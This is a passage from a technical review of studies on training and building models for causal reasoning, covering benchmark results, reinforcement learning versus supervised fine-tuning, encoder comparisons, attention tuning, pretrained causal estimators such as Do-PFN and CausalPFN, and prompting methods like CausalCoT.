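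If other questions of this type follow the same pattern, a model that reads them correctly will be marked wrong. That could explain why o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all score between 22% and 32% on this quantity, but it doesn't explain most of the gap between o3 and the trained model. Leaving this quantity out raises o3's average only to 59.7%, compared with 94.1% for the trained model.

The questions about bounds have a different weakness, which is that the correct answer is often 1. When nothing confounds treatment and recovery, the upper bound on the probability of sufficiency is the recovery rate with treatment divided by the failure rate without it, capped at 1. The cap applies whenever the recovery rates with and without treatment add up to at least 1. In the printed example, the ratio is 1.68 before the cap.

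### Reworded and incomplete questions

Chen and colleagues made five further test sets of 700 questions each to test whether the model had learned more than the benchmark's phrasing. In one, DeepSeek-R1 reworded every question. The models trained with GRPO and PPO averaged 85.7% on these, down from 92.8%, while DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 57.0% to 65.2%. In its version, the traffic question is whether the probability would be *reduced*, which makes the stored answer correct, so corrections like this may have contributed to the increase.

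Another set also removes the line that names the quantity to calculate. GRPO and PPO averaged 89.6%, while supervised fine-tuning fell to 39.5% and DeepSeek-R1 to 37.5%. Without that line, however, it is unclear which number to report for the traffic question. The probability under high congestion, 0.0511, would be as sensible an answer as the difference of 0.3847. Training on thousands of similar questions teaches a model which quantity the benchmark counts as correct, so DeepSeek-R1's low score is poor evidence that it misunderstands causal questions. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is fairer, because that model was also trained on the same kinds of question.

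Success on this test also depended on details of the training. A model trained with GRPO but without a reward for putting its reasoning in the required format scored 94.1% on CaLM but only 65.1% on this test. A model trained with GRPO only on questions with meaningful variable names scored 89.1% on CaLM and 52.7% on this test. Including questions with invented names apparently helped by making the training data more varied, as seeing more causal graphs did for the small networks.

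The missing-information test removes two necessary probabilities from each question and tells the model to answer "LACK_CONDITION" if it can't solve the problem. The model scored 51.9% after the warm-up and 86.5% after GRPO. This is encouraging because nothing in the described training rewarded that answer. But a model that always gave it would score 100%, and Chen and colleagues did not mix in solvable questions under the same instruction. In another test, they added two irrelevant probabilities to each question. The model scored 92.0% after GRPO, which shows that it can ignore distractions, but that prompt didn't offer the option of refusing.

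Existing benchmarks from other sources are a better check on transfer. The model gained 66 points on CaLM after GRPO, but much less on these benchmarks. Its score rose from 57.7% to 71.9% on CLadder, which is fairly similar to CaLM, from 43.3% to 47.2% on CLEAR, which tests understanding of causal graphs, and from 80.3% to 80.5% on CausalProbe's easy news questions. The training made the model reliable at seven calculations, but these results don't establish that a 14B model reasons about causes better than o3.

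### The same training at other sizes

Chen and colleagues repeated the training with other models. All of the figures below are for CaLM.

| Starting model | Untrained | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 15.1% | 41.1% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 15.4% | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 21.3% | 56.0% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 27.2% | 70.2% | 93.5% |
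| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 29.6% | 72.7% | 91.6% |

They suggest that the choice of algorithm may matter more than size, because the 14B and 32B models finish so close together. That holds for those two models, which had little room left to improve, but the 7B and 14B models finish 35 points apart with the same algorithm. The 8B Llama model also beats the 7B Qwen model by almost 28 points, so size isn't the only factor among the smaller models either. The small drop from 14B to 32B is no reason to think that larger models learn causal reasoning less well.

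### When reinforcement learning has something to reinforce

Lu and colleagues test more cleanly how size and training interact. Their fully specified questions have ten binary variables, and an answer counts as correct only if it is within 0.01 of the true probability. They trained ordinary Qwen2.5 models on 8,000 questions from one of Pearl's levels at a time and tested them on causal models not seen in training. The figures exclude questions where ignoring the observation or intervention would give practically the same answer.

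| Questions | Size | Untrained, with steps | Reinforcement learning, with steps | Supervised, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 3B | 16.5% | 50.0% | 56.4% |
| Intervention | 7B | 51.0% | 90.4% | 58.2% |
| Intervention | 32B | 89.4% | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| Association | 3B | 7.2% | 26.3% | 36.0% |
| Association | 7B | 18.6% | 57.4% | 40.4% |
| Association | 32B | 58.7% | 78.0% | 48.0% |
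| Counterfactual | 3B | 3.7% | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Counterfactual | 7B | 7.3% | 13.6% | 15.3% |
| Counterfactual | 32B | 11.0% | 16.4% | 18.1% |

A 32B model with no causal training, but allowed to write out its reasoning before answering, beat a 32B model fine-tuned on causal tasks to answer directly. The gap was 20 points on intervention and 11 on association.

Training can also make up for size. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model did about as well on both intervention and association as the 32B model did without it. This supports the budget claim for someone who needs exactly these calculations, but the training itself takes compute. The 7B model generated about 1.9 million solutions over 7,500 steps, with eight questions per step and 32 attempts per question.

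This does not hold for the 3B model, even though it improved from 16.5% to 50.0%. The trained 3B model has nearly the same average on intervention questions as the untrained 7B model, but it does much worse on the harder ones. It solves 90% of the easy questions, in which at most two variables matter, and 9% of those in which three or four do. The untrained 7B model solves 62% and 52%, respectively. Reinforcement learning taught the 3B model to skip the calculation. The share of its solutions with no attempt to sum over the other variables rose from about 36% before training to 80% afterwards.

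The reward favored immediate answers because the 3B model's step-by-step attempts almost never succeeded, while an immediate answer was sometimes right on an easy question. Training of Xun's large network may have stopped too early. Lu and colleagues checked for this problem by training the 3B model four times as long, which matched the computing power they had used for the larger models, but its intervention score rose by only two points.

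Among small models, dedicated training therefore helps more as model size increases. A larger model produces correct solutions more often, and reinforcement learning can then make them more frequent. At 32 billion parameters, the intervention score is already near its maximum, so the gain from training shrinks again.

Training mainly improved how the models handled probabilities. A program that used OpenAI's o4-mini to check the written steps found derivation errors in 40% of the 7B model's intervention solutions before training and 16% afterwards. Skill at one level also carried over to another. The 32B model trained only on association questions scored 97.5% on intervention questions, the same as the one trained on interventions. Presumably it could already work out how an intervention changes a causal graph, and mainly needed practice in calculating the resulting probabilities.

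Reinforcement learning outperforms supervised training in the table partly because the main supervised models were trained on answers without reasoning steps. To address this, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on correct solutions, including reasoning steps, that it had produced before causal training. It scored 75.8% on interventions, compared with 58.2% after training on answers alone and 90.4% after reinforcement learning. On association, adding reasoning steps did not change the supervised score. Learning from fresh attempts therefore had a benefit beyond providing reasoning steps to learn from.

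### Counterfactuals remain hard

No method worked well on the counterfactual questions. A full solution requires two copies of the causal model, one for what happened and one for the imagined case, with the same hidden terms in both. Lu and colleagues found no attempt at this in the solutions they read, from before or after training, and explaining the method in the prompt didn't help.

Supervised training's lead over reinforcement learning on these questions is small and depends on which questions are included. At 32B, the lead is about 12 of the 712 questions in the table. On all 8,000 counterfactual questions, including those where the observation or intervention hardly matters, reinforcement learning leads 73% to 59%. Models did far better on a set of 790 small deterministic counterfactual puzzles from CLadder. The 32B model that writes out its steps solved 99% of these even without causal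 post-training.

A more promising result comes from *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which turns Pearl's three steps into questions about short computer programs. Suppose a program has a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. If the input x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. If x is larger, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and r times x otherwise. Someone runs it with x = 10 and gets −6. What would the result have been with x = 20? The first run implies that r was 4, so the answer is 24. The question is counterfactual rather than interventional because it requires inferring r from the first run.

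They trained Qwen2.5 models on programs built from simple if-else branches and then tested them on less familiar ones. Their supervised models imitated full reasoning steps from a 32B reasoning model, so this comparison doesn't have the flaw in Lu and colleagues' main one. Some questions have several correct answers, so the table shows how often each model gave exactly the right set.

| Model | If-else | Longer if-else | Three hidden numbers | While loops |
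|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 5.3% | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| 1.5B, supervised | 44.4% | 32.0% | 20.7% | 2.4% |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 20.2% | 39.6% | 25.2% | 4.2% |
| 7B, untrained | 13.9% | 28.2% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| 7B, supervised | 59.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 67.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% | 8.1% |
| 32B, untrained | 17.2% | 29.9% | 34.8% | 6.2% |
| 72B, untrained | 20.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% | 9.0% |
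| 32B reasoning model, no causal training | 69.1% | 77.9% | 47.9% | 63.1% |

Reinforcement learning transferred better than supervised training to every unfamiliar kind of program. It also raised scores on everyday mathematics problems with a hidden quantity, such as an unknown service fee, while supervised training did not. Models as small as 1.5 billion parameters benefited, so the failure at 3 billion in Lu and colleagues' study doesn't mark a fixed threshold. A model needs to succeed occasionally at the particular task to benefit, and these programs are easier than ten-variable probability problems.

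The causally trained 7B model roughly matches a model ten times its size without that training on the two hardest kinds of program, and beats it on the others. But DeepSeek's 32B reasoning model (bottom row of the table), which generated the supervised models' training solutions, solves 63% of the while-loop questions, compared with 6% for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. General reasoning training improved performance on unfamiliar counterfactual problems much more than causal training did for the 7B model.

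Vashishtha and colleagues also report that larger models calculate better without getting better at inferring hidden causes. They had o4-mini rate each solution's plan and arithmetic separately. Among untrained models, the arithmetic ratings rose with size, but the 7B model's plans rated higher than the 32B model's on three of the four kinds of program. These plan ratings are weak evidence that inference declines with size, because one of the faults they list is trying every possible value of the hidden number, which is a valid way to infer it when there are only seven. Larger models also gave more correct answers on all four kinds of program.

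Size may help some causal tasks and not others. *When Does Pre-Trained Capacity Help Causal Learning?* (Xu, Lei and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compares Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters in two systems. One estimates how much a treatment affects each individual, using a standard dataset of 747 people. Its typical error hardly changed with size, at 1.780 for the smaller model and 1.796 for the larger. The other system writes out what would have happened under a different treatment, such as how a piece of code would look with or without a review. The share of its programs that passed their tests rose from 26.7% with the smaller model to 57.5% with the larger. Xu and colleagues suggest distinguishing a model's available capacity from its convertible capacity, the part that a given kind of training can put to use. They rightly decline to call the result a scaling law. The study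 has two sizes, three runs each and only 340 pairs of code samples. It also didn't test the models before training, so the larger one may simply have been better at programming already.

### What causal training costs elsewhere

CauGym provides the main direct evidence on the side-effect claim. Chen and colleagues gave the 14B model three mathematics tests before and after causal training. With GRPO, its average score went from 72.7% to 72.9%. Its MATH 500 score fell from 93.8% to 92.4% and its AMC 2023 score from 86.7% to 85.5%, while its Minerva Math score rose from 37.5% to 40.8%. The AMC scores are all multiples of 1/83, so the AMC drop is a single question. None of the five training methods changed the average by more than 1.5 points.

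The unchanged CausalProbe score adds a little to this, because its questions are about news articles rather than calculations. Mathematics is still only one kind of general ability.

Supervised training lowered scores on some related tasks. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a 32B model to answer hard counterfactual questions directly, its score on the 790 simple puzzles fell from 81.4% to 70.6%. Reinforcement learning on the same hard questions caused no such drop. Vashishtha and colleagues found that supervised training slightly lowered the 3B and 7B models' already very low scores on while loops.

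Research on other subjects suggests that the losses from supervised training can be far larger. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average fall of 33.2 points in general abilities, including following instructions and understanding several languages. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025) describes a 250-million-parameter model trained on mathematics. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 81.0% to 16.5% within 1,000 steps. Devoting about 6% of the training examples to that task prevented the collapse, so such losses may be easy to avoid once someone checks for them.

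Apparent losses need checking too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of teaching models to reason in Greek, all 12 fine-tuned versions seemed to lose three points on common sense, but the loss came from the way the test elicited answers. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on questions generated by simple rules improved scores on real questions that require combining several facts, and that more of this training helped further.

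None of the causal training studies tested translation, conversation or instruction-following before and after training. Chen and colleagues have released their trained 14B model, and the model they started from is also public, so anyone could run those tests on both.

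## Changes to the network: encoders, attention and pretrained causal estimators

Causal post-training doesn't change a model's architecture, which some researchers suspect is part of the problem. They have tried networks that read in both directions, attention trained to follow causal links, and small transformers pretrained on simulated causal data instead of text. Some of these networks do well at a narrow task with a tiny fraction of a language model's parameters. Crediting the architecture for that would require comparing two networks of the same size, trained on the same data, that differ only in architecture, but most of these studies change something else as well.

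### Reading in one direction or both

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word and updates it layer by layer, using attention to bring in information from other words. Each word can draw on the whole input in an encoder, but only on what came before it in a decoder-only model.

Roy, M and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* that this matters when many conditions must hold at once. Suppose a problem states that Batman is kind and generous, gives the rules "helpful implies friendly" and then "kind and generous implies helpful", and asks whether Batman is friendly. In an encoder, one layer can register at the second rule that Batman is helpful, and the next layer can carry that back to the first rule. In a decoder-only model, nothing from the second rule can reach the earlier words of the first, so the model has to link the two at the words of the question.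 With a dozen rules in random order, it has to make many such links at a few words at the end, and if it misses one condition, it wrongly answers yes instead of no.

A decoder-only model can get around this by writing out intermediate conclusions. Once it has written "Batman is helpful", every later word can draw on that sentence, and the order of the rules stops mattering. The handicap should therefore be largest for models that answer immediately. A looped network, which runs its input through the same layers several times, might also help, since each pass could complete one more step in the chain, but Roy and colleagues did not test one.

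### Do encoders reason better?

They fine-tuned four models on 40,000 such problems, which needed zero to seven steps. One test used similar problems with up to eleven steps. The other also replaced the descriptive words with random characters, so that "Batman is kind" might become "Batman is a#d}". BART and Flan-T5 are encoder-decoders, in which an encoder processes the problem and a decoder generates the answer.

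| Model | Design | Parameters | Ordinary words | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Encoder | 110 million | 71% | 61% |
| BART-Base | Encoder-decoder | 139 million | 74% | 55% |
| Flan-T5-Base | Encoder-decoder | 250 million | 76% | 54% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Decoder-only | 1.7 billion | 73% | 53% |

The decoder-only model beats the pure encoder by two points with ordinary words. The case for encoders therefore depends on the random characters, where BERT leads Qwen3 by eight points.

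Part of that lead comes from how often each model answers yes. The published precision and recall figures imply that BERT answered yes to 78% of the random-character problems, while Qwen3 answered no to most of them. Slightly more than half of the correct answers are yes, so favoring yes gives better results than favoring no. Roy and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve, which this tendency does not affect. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true statement than to a randomly chosen false one. On random characters, BERT and Qwen3 tie at 0.60.

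With ordinary words, BERT leads Qwen3 by 0.76 to 0.50 on the same measure, but the 0.50 is hard to believe. It would mean Qwen3 couldn't tell true statements from false ones at all, yet it correctly labeled about 75% of the false statements and 72% of the true ones. The scores used for the ranking probably didn't match the answers Qwen3 gave.

Qwen3 also lost points for formatting, because about 8% of its outputs contained no usable label and were counted as wrong. Among its usable answers, Qwen3 was right about 80% of the time with ordinary words and 57% with random characters, compared with 71% and 61% for BERT. With random characters, nearly a fifth of Flan-T5's outputs were unusable, but it got about 66% of the rest right, which is better than BERT's 61%.

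Roy and colleagues' figures for BERT and Qwen3 don't support their claim that the encoders' advantage widens as the chains get longer. On random characters, BERT's lead peaks at 23 points on three-step problems and falls to 3 to 5 points beyond seven steps, where BERT averages 52% and is practically guessing. With ordinary words, the two models average 57% and 58% on problems longer than any in training, so neither learned a rule that it could extend to longer chains.

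The paper also measures how consistently the models' internal states change from one reasoning step to the next. Between six and eleven steps, BERT's changes stay the most consistent and Qwen3's the least. Roy and colleagues take this as evidence that encoders preserve logical structure. But BERT's answers at those depths are often no better than Qwen3's, so the consistency does not seem to make it much more accurate.

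### Large models on the same problems

GPT-5, with no fine-tuning, scored almost 100% on both tests. OpenAI hasn't published its architecture, but if it is decoder-only, as Roy and colleagues assume, then a model that reads from left to right can still do well on these tests. GPT-5 took about 90 hours on a test that BERT finished in about ten minutes. The GPT-5 figure is rough because it includes any delays on the provider's servers. The BERT figure leaves out the fine-tuning and the 40,000 solved problems it required.

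Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 93% with ordinary words to about 65% with random characters. That looks like the dependence on familiar names that Yu and Zhou found, but the errors have an odd pattern. A zero-step problem states the fact in question outright, and the answer is always yes. Claude got 44.5% of these right, but 73% of three-step problems. At every depth, it said yes to about half of the true statements or fewer, while getting at least 80% of the false ones right.

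Failed calls could produce this pattern. Roy and colleagues retried each failed call up to five times and recorded the answer as no if it still failed. They also capped reasoning models at 5,000 tokens of output, and random characters use up tokens quickly. If around half of Claude's calls failed, it would miss about half of the true statements however easy they were. The published scores aren't enough to confirm this, but the drop is poor evidence about Claude's reasoning until somebody checks how many calls failed.

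### Deduction is not yet causal reasoning

The larger objection is that these problems don't involve causation. Roy and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that many causal judgments rely on deduction, and a model that can't chain rules will struggle with a long causal graph. But a rule of inference doesn't distinguish observing a change from making it. "If the barometer falls, a storm is coming" works for someone watching the barometer, but not for someone pushing its needle down by hand. The test doesn't require a model to make this distinction, and it includes no interventions, confounders or probabilities.

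The models also differ in much more than reading direction. Qwen3 has 15 times as many parameters as BERT and had entirely different pretraining. Roy and colleagues used the same learning rate for all four models and report training them on the proof steps as well as the answers. BERT does not write text, so it presumably received those steps in a different form. Roy and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues that found encoders and decoder-only models about equally good at a similar kind of logic.

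A cleaner test would take little compute. The rule about which words can draw on which others has no parameters of its own, so one could train two small networks from scratch on the same problems, identical except for that rule, and have both answer only yes or no. Without such a test, the results support fine-tuning a small model for a narrow, repetitive deduction task, but they don't show that encoders are better at causal reasoning.

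### Training attention to follow causes

Another approach keeps the decoder-only design and changes what its attention learns. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, short for Causal Attention Tuning, start by writing a few examples that mark which words in a problem determine which words in the answer. A helper language model then marks the rest of the training data in the same way. During fine-tuning, the model pays a penalty whenever its attention neglects the marked words:

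penalty = Σ_i max(0, α − C_i / N_i)

Here C_i is the average attention that word i gives to its marked causes, N_i is the average it gives to the other words, and α is a threshold. If α is 0.3 and the marked words get an average of 0.01 while the others get 0.10, the ratio C_i/N_i is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.2. The penalty disappears once the ratio reaches 0.3, so the marked words can still get less attention than the rest without penalty. Training adds the penalty to the usual error in predicting the next word, with a weight that shrinks at each pass through the data, and the finished model runs like any other.

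Han and colleagues built a task in which a model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer from a list of attributes. In the training data, clothing size tracks body weight, which is one of the causes of cancer in this invented world. In the main test, clothing size no longer tracks body weight, so a model that learned to rely on it will fail. This makes the task closer to a question about intervention than anything in the BERT comparison.

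The paper compares each model with the same model fine-tuned on the same examples and settings but without the penalty. Across 20 comparisons, the penalty raised accuracy with the link broken by an average of 7.6 points and never lowered it. The median gain of about six points is a better guide than the two much larger gains the paper highlights. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 64.5% to 90.5% on the medium-sized training set, but without the penalty it scored 86% on the small set and 88% on the large one, so most of this gain comes from an unusually low baseline score. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 25.4% to 55.9% on a harder version with full fine-tuning, but only from 38.7% to 46.1% with a lighter method that trains far fewer parameters.

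Han and colleagues conclude that a larger model does not solve the problem, though their baselines suggest that scale helps a little. With the lighter fine-tuning method and the link broken, average accuracy was 46% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), 70% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 72% for Llama 3.1 8B. The biggest difference is between two models of nearly the same size, so pretraining seems to matter more here than the number of parameters. All three models still did worse when clothing size stopped being informative.

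On ordinary tests of arithmetic and science questions, the penalty added 1.6 points on average. The gain is small, but it suggests that the method does little harm elsewhere.

This is the best-matched comparison of the group, because both models have the same size, pretraining and examples. However, the penalty gives one model labels for which words are causes, and the baseline never receives them. A fairer control would also give the baseline the labels and have it write them out as text, which would show whether putting them into the attention matters. As it stands, the experiment shows that a model can use causal knowledge supplied to it. Han and colleagues did not test models above 10 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the helper model's labels could introduce biases.

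### Causal structure in a network trained only to predict

TabPFN is a transformer that works on tables instead of text. Given a table of examples, such as patients with known outcomes, and a new row without an outcome, it predicts the missing value in a single pass, without changing its parameters. It is a prior-data fitted network (PFN), a type of network that learns from simulated tables. TabPFN's developers generated millions of these tables, each from a random structural causal model. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) points out that training draws fresh simulated data for every batch, which exposes the network to as much variety as possible. In that sense, these small networks have very broad training data, though all of it is of one kind.

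TabPFN's training rewards only prediction, which is Pearl's level of association. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) tests whether the network learns the causal graphs anyway. The researchers froze TabPFN and trained a second network, the decoder, to predict the graph's arrows from TabPFN's internal activity. They tested it on 500 new simulated tables with 5 to 20 variables. Half the rows in each table came from interventions, and the input marked which values the interventions had set.

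On the same kind of ranking measure that Roy and colleagues used, the decoder came close to AVICI, a network built specifically to find causal graphs, and beat several conventional algorithms. It worked best on activity from layers four to six of TabPFN's 12 layers. It did worse when the researchers gave TabPFN random parameters, so its performance depended partly on what TabPFN had learned. It also did worse when they retrained TabPFN to predict badly. In this network, then, predictive skill and causal information went together rather than trading off.

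As the number of variables grew, more of the arrows that the decoder ranked highly were wrong. The decoder's design mattered about as much as the choice of TabPFN's parameters. Also, reading something from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Butkus and Kriegeskorte checked this in their small transformer by altering its activity, but nobody did that here.

### Pretraining on simulated interventions

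Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, kept TabPFN's general design and changed what the network has to predict. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a random structural causal model.
2. Generate a table of observations from it, with a treatment, an outcome and other variables.
3. Generate new individuals from the same model, record their features before treatment, set the treatment by an outside action, and compute the outcome.
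4. Give the network the table, one individual's features and the chosen treatment, and adjust its parameters to make the computed outcome more probable.

Do-PFN trains on millions of simulated causal models. A user can then give it a real table and ask what would happen under treatment. The network never receives the causal graph. It has 7.3 million parameters, less than 0.5% as many as Qwen3-1.7B, and training took 48 hours on one ordinary graphics card.

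The most informative baseline is Dont-PFN, a network that Robertson and colleagues trained on the same kinds of simulated model as Do-PFN, but to predict observed outcomes instead of the results of interventions. Do-PFN had significantly lower error across six types of causal graph, with 100 simulated tables for each. Ordinary prediction networks did about as well as Do-PFN on a further type, where treatment is unrelated to the other variables and so observed outcomes and the results of interventions are much the same. This is what one would expect if Do-PFN had learned the difference between the two. The comparison with Dont-PFN shows the value of a training target, not of an architecture.

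Do-PFN also came close to methods that received the true causal graph. This result is consistent with the hierarchy theorem. Robertson and colleagues state that they have not made every effect recoverable, and they prove only that training minimizes the network's average error over the simulated models.

The records in the table of 1,000 patients fit an effect of 0.10 if Z is severity and −0.20 if Z is blood pressure measured after treatment. If both causal graphs were equally common among simulated tables like this one, the prediction with the lowest average error would be −0.05, which is wrong under either graph.

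Ideally, the network's output would show when the data can't settle the answer. Do-PFN's predictions became suitably uncertain when there was a hidden confounder. But Do-PFN predicts outcomes, not effects, so for a yes-or-no outcome like recovery it gives only a single probability. That probability doesn't show whether the network puts weight on two causal graphs or only one.

### Assuming that nothing is hidden

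Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, avoid the ambiguity by assuming strong ignorability in all their simulations. This means that the other columns in the table account for all confounding and that every kind of individual has some chance of getting each treatment. The network learns to predict the average outcome for each kind of individual under each treatment, along with a range of plausible values. They prove that, with enough data, such estimates become correct for nearly all the simulated models if and only if observations determine the effects in those models.

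With the 1,000 patients, a perfectly trained CausalPFN would treat Z as a confounder and return 0.10, even if Z is blood pressure. If it is, the user has to know to leave that column out to get the right answer. The network automates the choice of statistical method, but someone still has to decide which variables cause which.

Balazadeh and colleagues report that CausalPFN had the best average rank over 310 standard estimation tasks and was much faster than the other methods, which need tuning for each new table. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) partly supports this ranking. On one of the same benchmarks, which adds simulated outcomes to real data on premature infants, CausalPFN was the best of the existing methods, but a newer pretrained estimator did better.

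### How the pretrained estimators do elsewhere

In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026) tested CausalPFN on simulated clinical data that met its assumptions. One scenario, based on a real medical dataset, had a true effect of −0.062. With 200 patients, the raw difference between treated and untreated was off by 0.059 on average. CausalPFN removed only about half of the confounding and was off by 0.030 on average, while an adjustment based on ordinary logistic regression was off by 0.005.

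CausalPFN's 95% intervals contained the true effect 76.3% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the logistic regression method and 76.8% for the unadjusted difference. CausalPFN took one second and the regression took three, so speed was little reason to prefer it.

The simulations used in training may be the cause. A PFN combines the evidence in the table with assumptions learned from its training, and *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes how these assumptions can distort the estimated effect when real data differ from the simulations, a problem it calls "prior-induced confounding bias". *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) finds that existing causal PFNs differ mainly in which causal structures their simulations assume.

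*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest independent comparison. It compares Do-PFN, CausalPFN and a related network, CausalFM, with older methods. It also tests TabPFN, the pure predictor, combined with explicit causal formulas. TabPFN predicts outcomes with and without treatment, and a fixed procedure such as the X-Learner or DR-Learner turns these predictions into effect estimates.

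The table gives the average squared error in the estimated effects, so lower is better. ACIC 2016 combines real background data on pregnancies and children with simulated treatments and outcomes. The two LaLonde sets concern a job-training program's effect on earnings, and their errors are in millions.

| Method | ACIC 2016 | LaLonde-PSID | LaLonde-CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 3.2 | 44 | 11 |
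| Do-PFN | 31.5 | 373 | 81 |
| CausalFM | 23.6 | 423 | 86 |
| Causal forest | 8.3 | 439 | 96 |
| CFRNet | 11.4 | 18 | 19 |
| TabPFN with X-Learner | 1.1 | 456 | 145 |
| TabPFN with DR-Learner | 1.2 | 43 | 15 |

Do-PFN has the highest error on ACIC 2016 of the ten methods tested, although it does well on simulations like those it was trained on. CausalPFN does much better. TabPFN with the DR-Learner is the most dependable combination. Its errors vary a lot between repetitions, though, and its near tie with CausalPFN on LaLonde-PSID means little. The choice of formula can matter more than the choice of network. Switching from the DR-Learner to the X-Learner multiplies TabPFN's error by about ten on both LaLonde sets.

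Jung and colleagues also changed simulated worlds in two ways to test what the estimates respond to. One change reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome but left the treatment effect alone. This is as if severe patients began to recover more often than mild ones, while the drug helped each group as much as before. CausalPFN's estimates moved when they should have stayed the same. The other change doubled the true effect, and Do-PFN's estimates tracked the increase poorly. TabPFN with explicit formulas generally did better on both tests.

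Another experiment kept each simulated world fixed and varied which extra variable the methods received. TabPFN with a suitable formula had the lowest error in three of the four versions, and CausalFM had the lowest in the other. The comparison was unequal because the formula encodes the extra variable's role, while CausalPFN and Do-PFN received most of these variables as ordinary columns. TabPFN-v3.5 is also a newer network. The result favors stating the causal assumptions explicitly, but it can't show that one network design is better than another.

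Jung and colleagues' last test used three real randomized trials, with outcomes recorded before treatment began, so the true effect was zero. CausalFM had the lowest error in one trial. In the other two, the best method was TabPFN with the S-Learner, which fits one model to treated and untreated people together. But a method that shrinks every effect toward zero will also have low error when the true effect is zero. Mourao and colleagues warn that the single-model approach tends to shrink effects this way, and when they used it with TabPFN, the estimates were off by 0.043 on average when the true effect was −0.062.

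### What a table leaves out

These networks answer a much narrower range of questions than a language model. A user must supply a table and mark the treatment column. Do-PFN handles only treatments with two values, and Robertson and colleagues leave counterfactuals to future work. *DCD-PFN* (2026) notes that Do-PFN and CausalFM fit the results of interventions as black boxes, so a user gets an estimate without a causal graph to check it against.

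They also work from numbers alone. Do-PFN may be unable to distinguish a column of severity scores from the day of admission from a column of blood pressures taken a week after treatment. A language model can read the column headings, or the doctor's notes, and work out which variable came first. The table of 1,000 patients lacked that information, and pretraining on simulated tables cannot supply it.

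## Explicit graphs, code and causal tools around an unchanged model

An obvious approach is to leave the language model unchanged, have it infer the direction of each arrow in the causal graph from the doctor's notes, and have a program do the arithmetic.

Such a system can make two kinds of mistake. A formulation error is a wrong causal graph, quantity or formula, and a calculation error is a wrong number from the right formula. In the example of the 1,000 patients, someone who mistakes severity for an effect of the treatment will report −0.20 even if they calculate correctly. Software should remove calculation errors, but it is less clear what removes formulation errors.

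### Six steps for a causal question

When Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023, they also proposed a prompt called CausalCoT (causal chain of thought). It tells the model to take six steps, which look like this for the severity example:

1. Extract the causal graph. Severity affects treatment and recovery, and treatment affects recovery.
2. Name the type of question. It asks for an average treatment effect.
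3. Write the question in symbols: P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)).
4. Collect the numbers given, which are four recovery rates and the share of severe cases.
5. Derive a formula that needs only those numbers: Σ_z P(Z = z) · [P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = z) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0, Z = z)].
6. Substitute and compute: 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.10. The effect is positive, so the answer is yes.

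CausalCoT raised GPT-4's accuracy on CLadder from 62.0% to 70.4%. Two years later, Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025), in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, found that it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 82.0% to 79.6%. The plain prompt they compared it with asked for a yes or no only at the end, so GPT-4o could already write out its own steps, and the prescribed steps apparently didn't help.

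They also tested two more elaborate methods. In CausalToT, the model writes three versions of each error-prone step, rates them from 1 to 10 and continues with the highest-rated one. In CausalPoT, the model writes a program that calls DoWhy, a Python library for causal inference, and receives the program's estimate before answering. The table shows GPT-4o's average accuracy over three versions of 1,000 questions, one with familiar names, one with mismatched names and one with nonsense words.

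| Method | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 91.7% | 91.0% | 67.7% | 82.0% |
| CausalCoT | 91.3% | 89.0% | 63.0% | 79.6% |
| CausalToT | 94.2% | 92.2% | 75.6% | 86.4% |
| CausalPoT | 90.4% | 93.1% | 90.0% | 90.8% |

Nearly all of the library's benefit is on counterfactual questions. With the library, GPT-4o also beat two reasoning models that had no tools, o3-mini (86.8%) and DeepSeek-R1 (88.1%). Some of the gain may come from the prompt, which included three solved programs, one for each of Pearl's levels. CLadder's answers are also partly predictable from surface patterns, although those patterns don't explain why the library helps so much at one level.

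The library also introduces sampling error, because CausalPoT's programs simulate data that match the stated probabilities and then estimate the effect from those data. With 1,000 simulated patients, the estimate for the severity example would typically be off by about 0.03. An error of that size is harmless when the effect is 0.10, but it could easily reverse the sign of an effect of 0.01.

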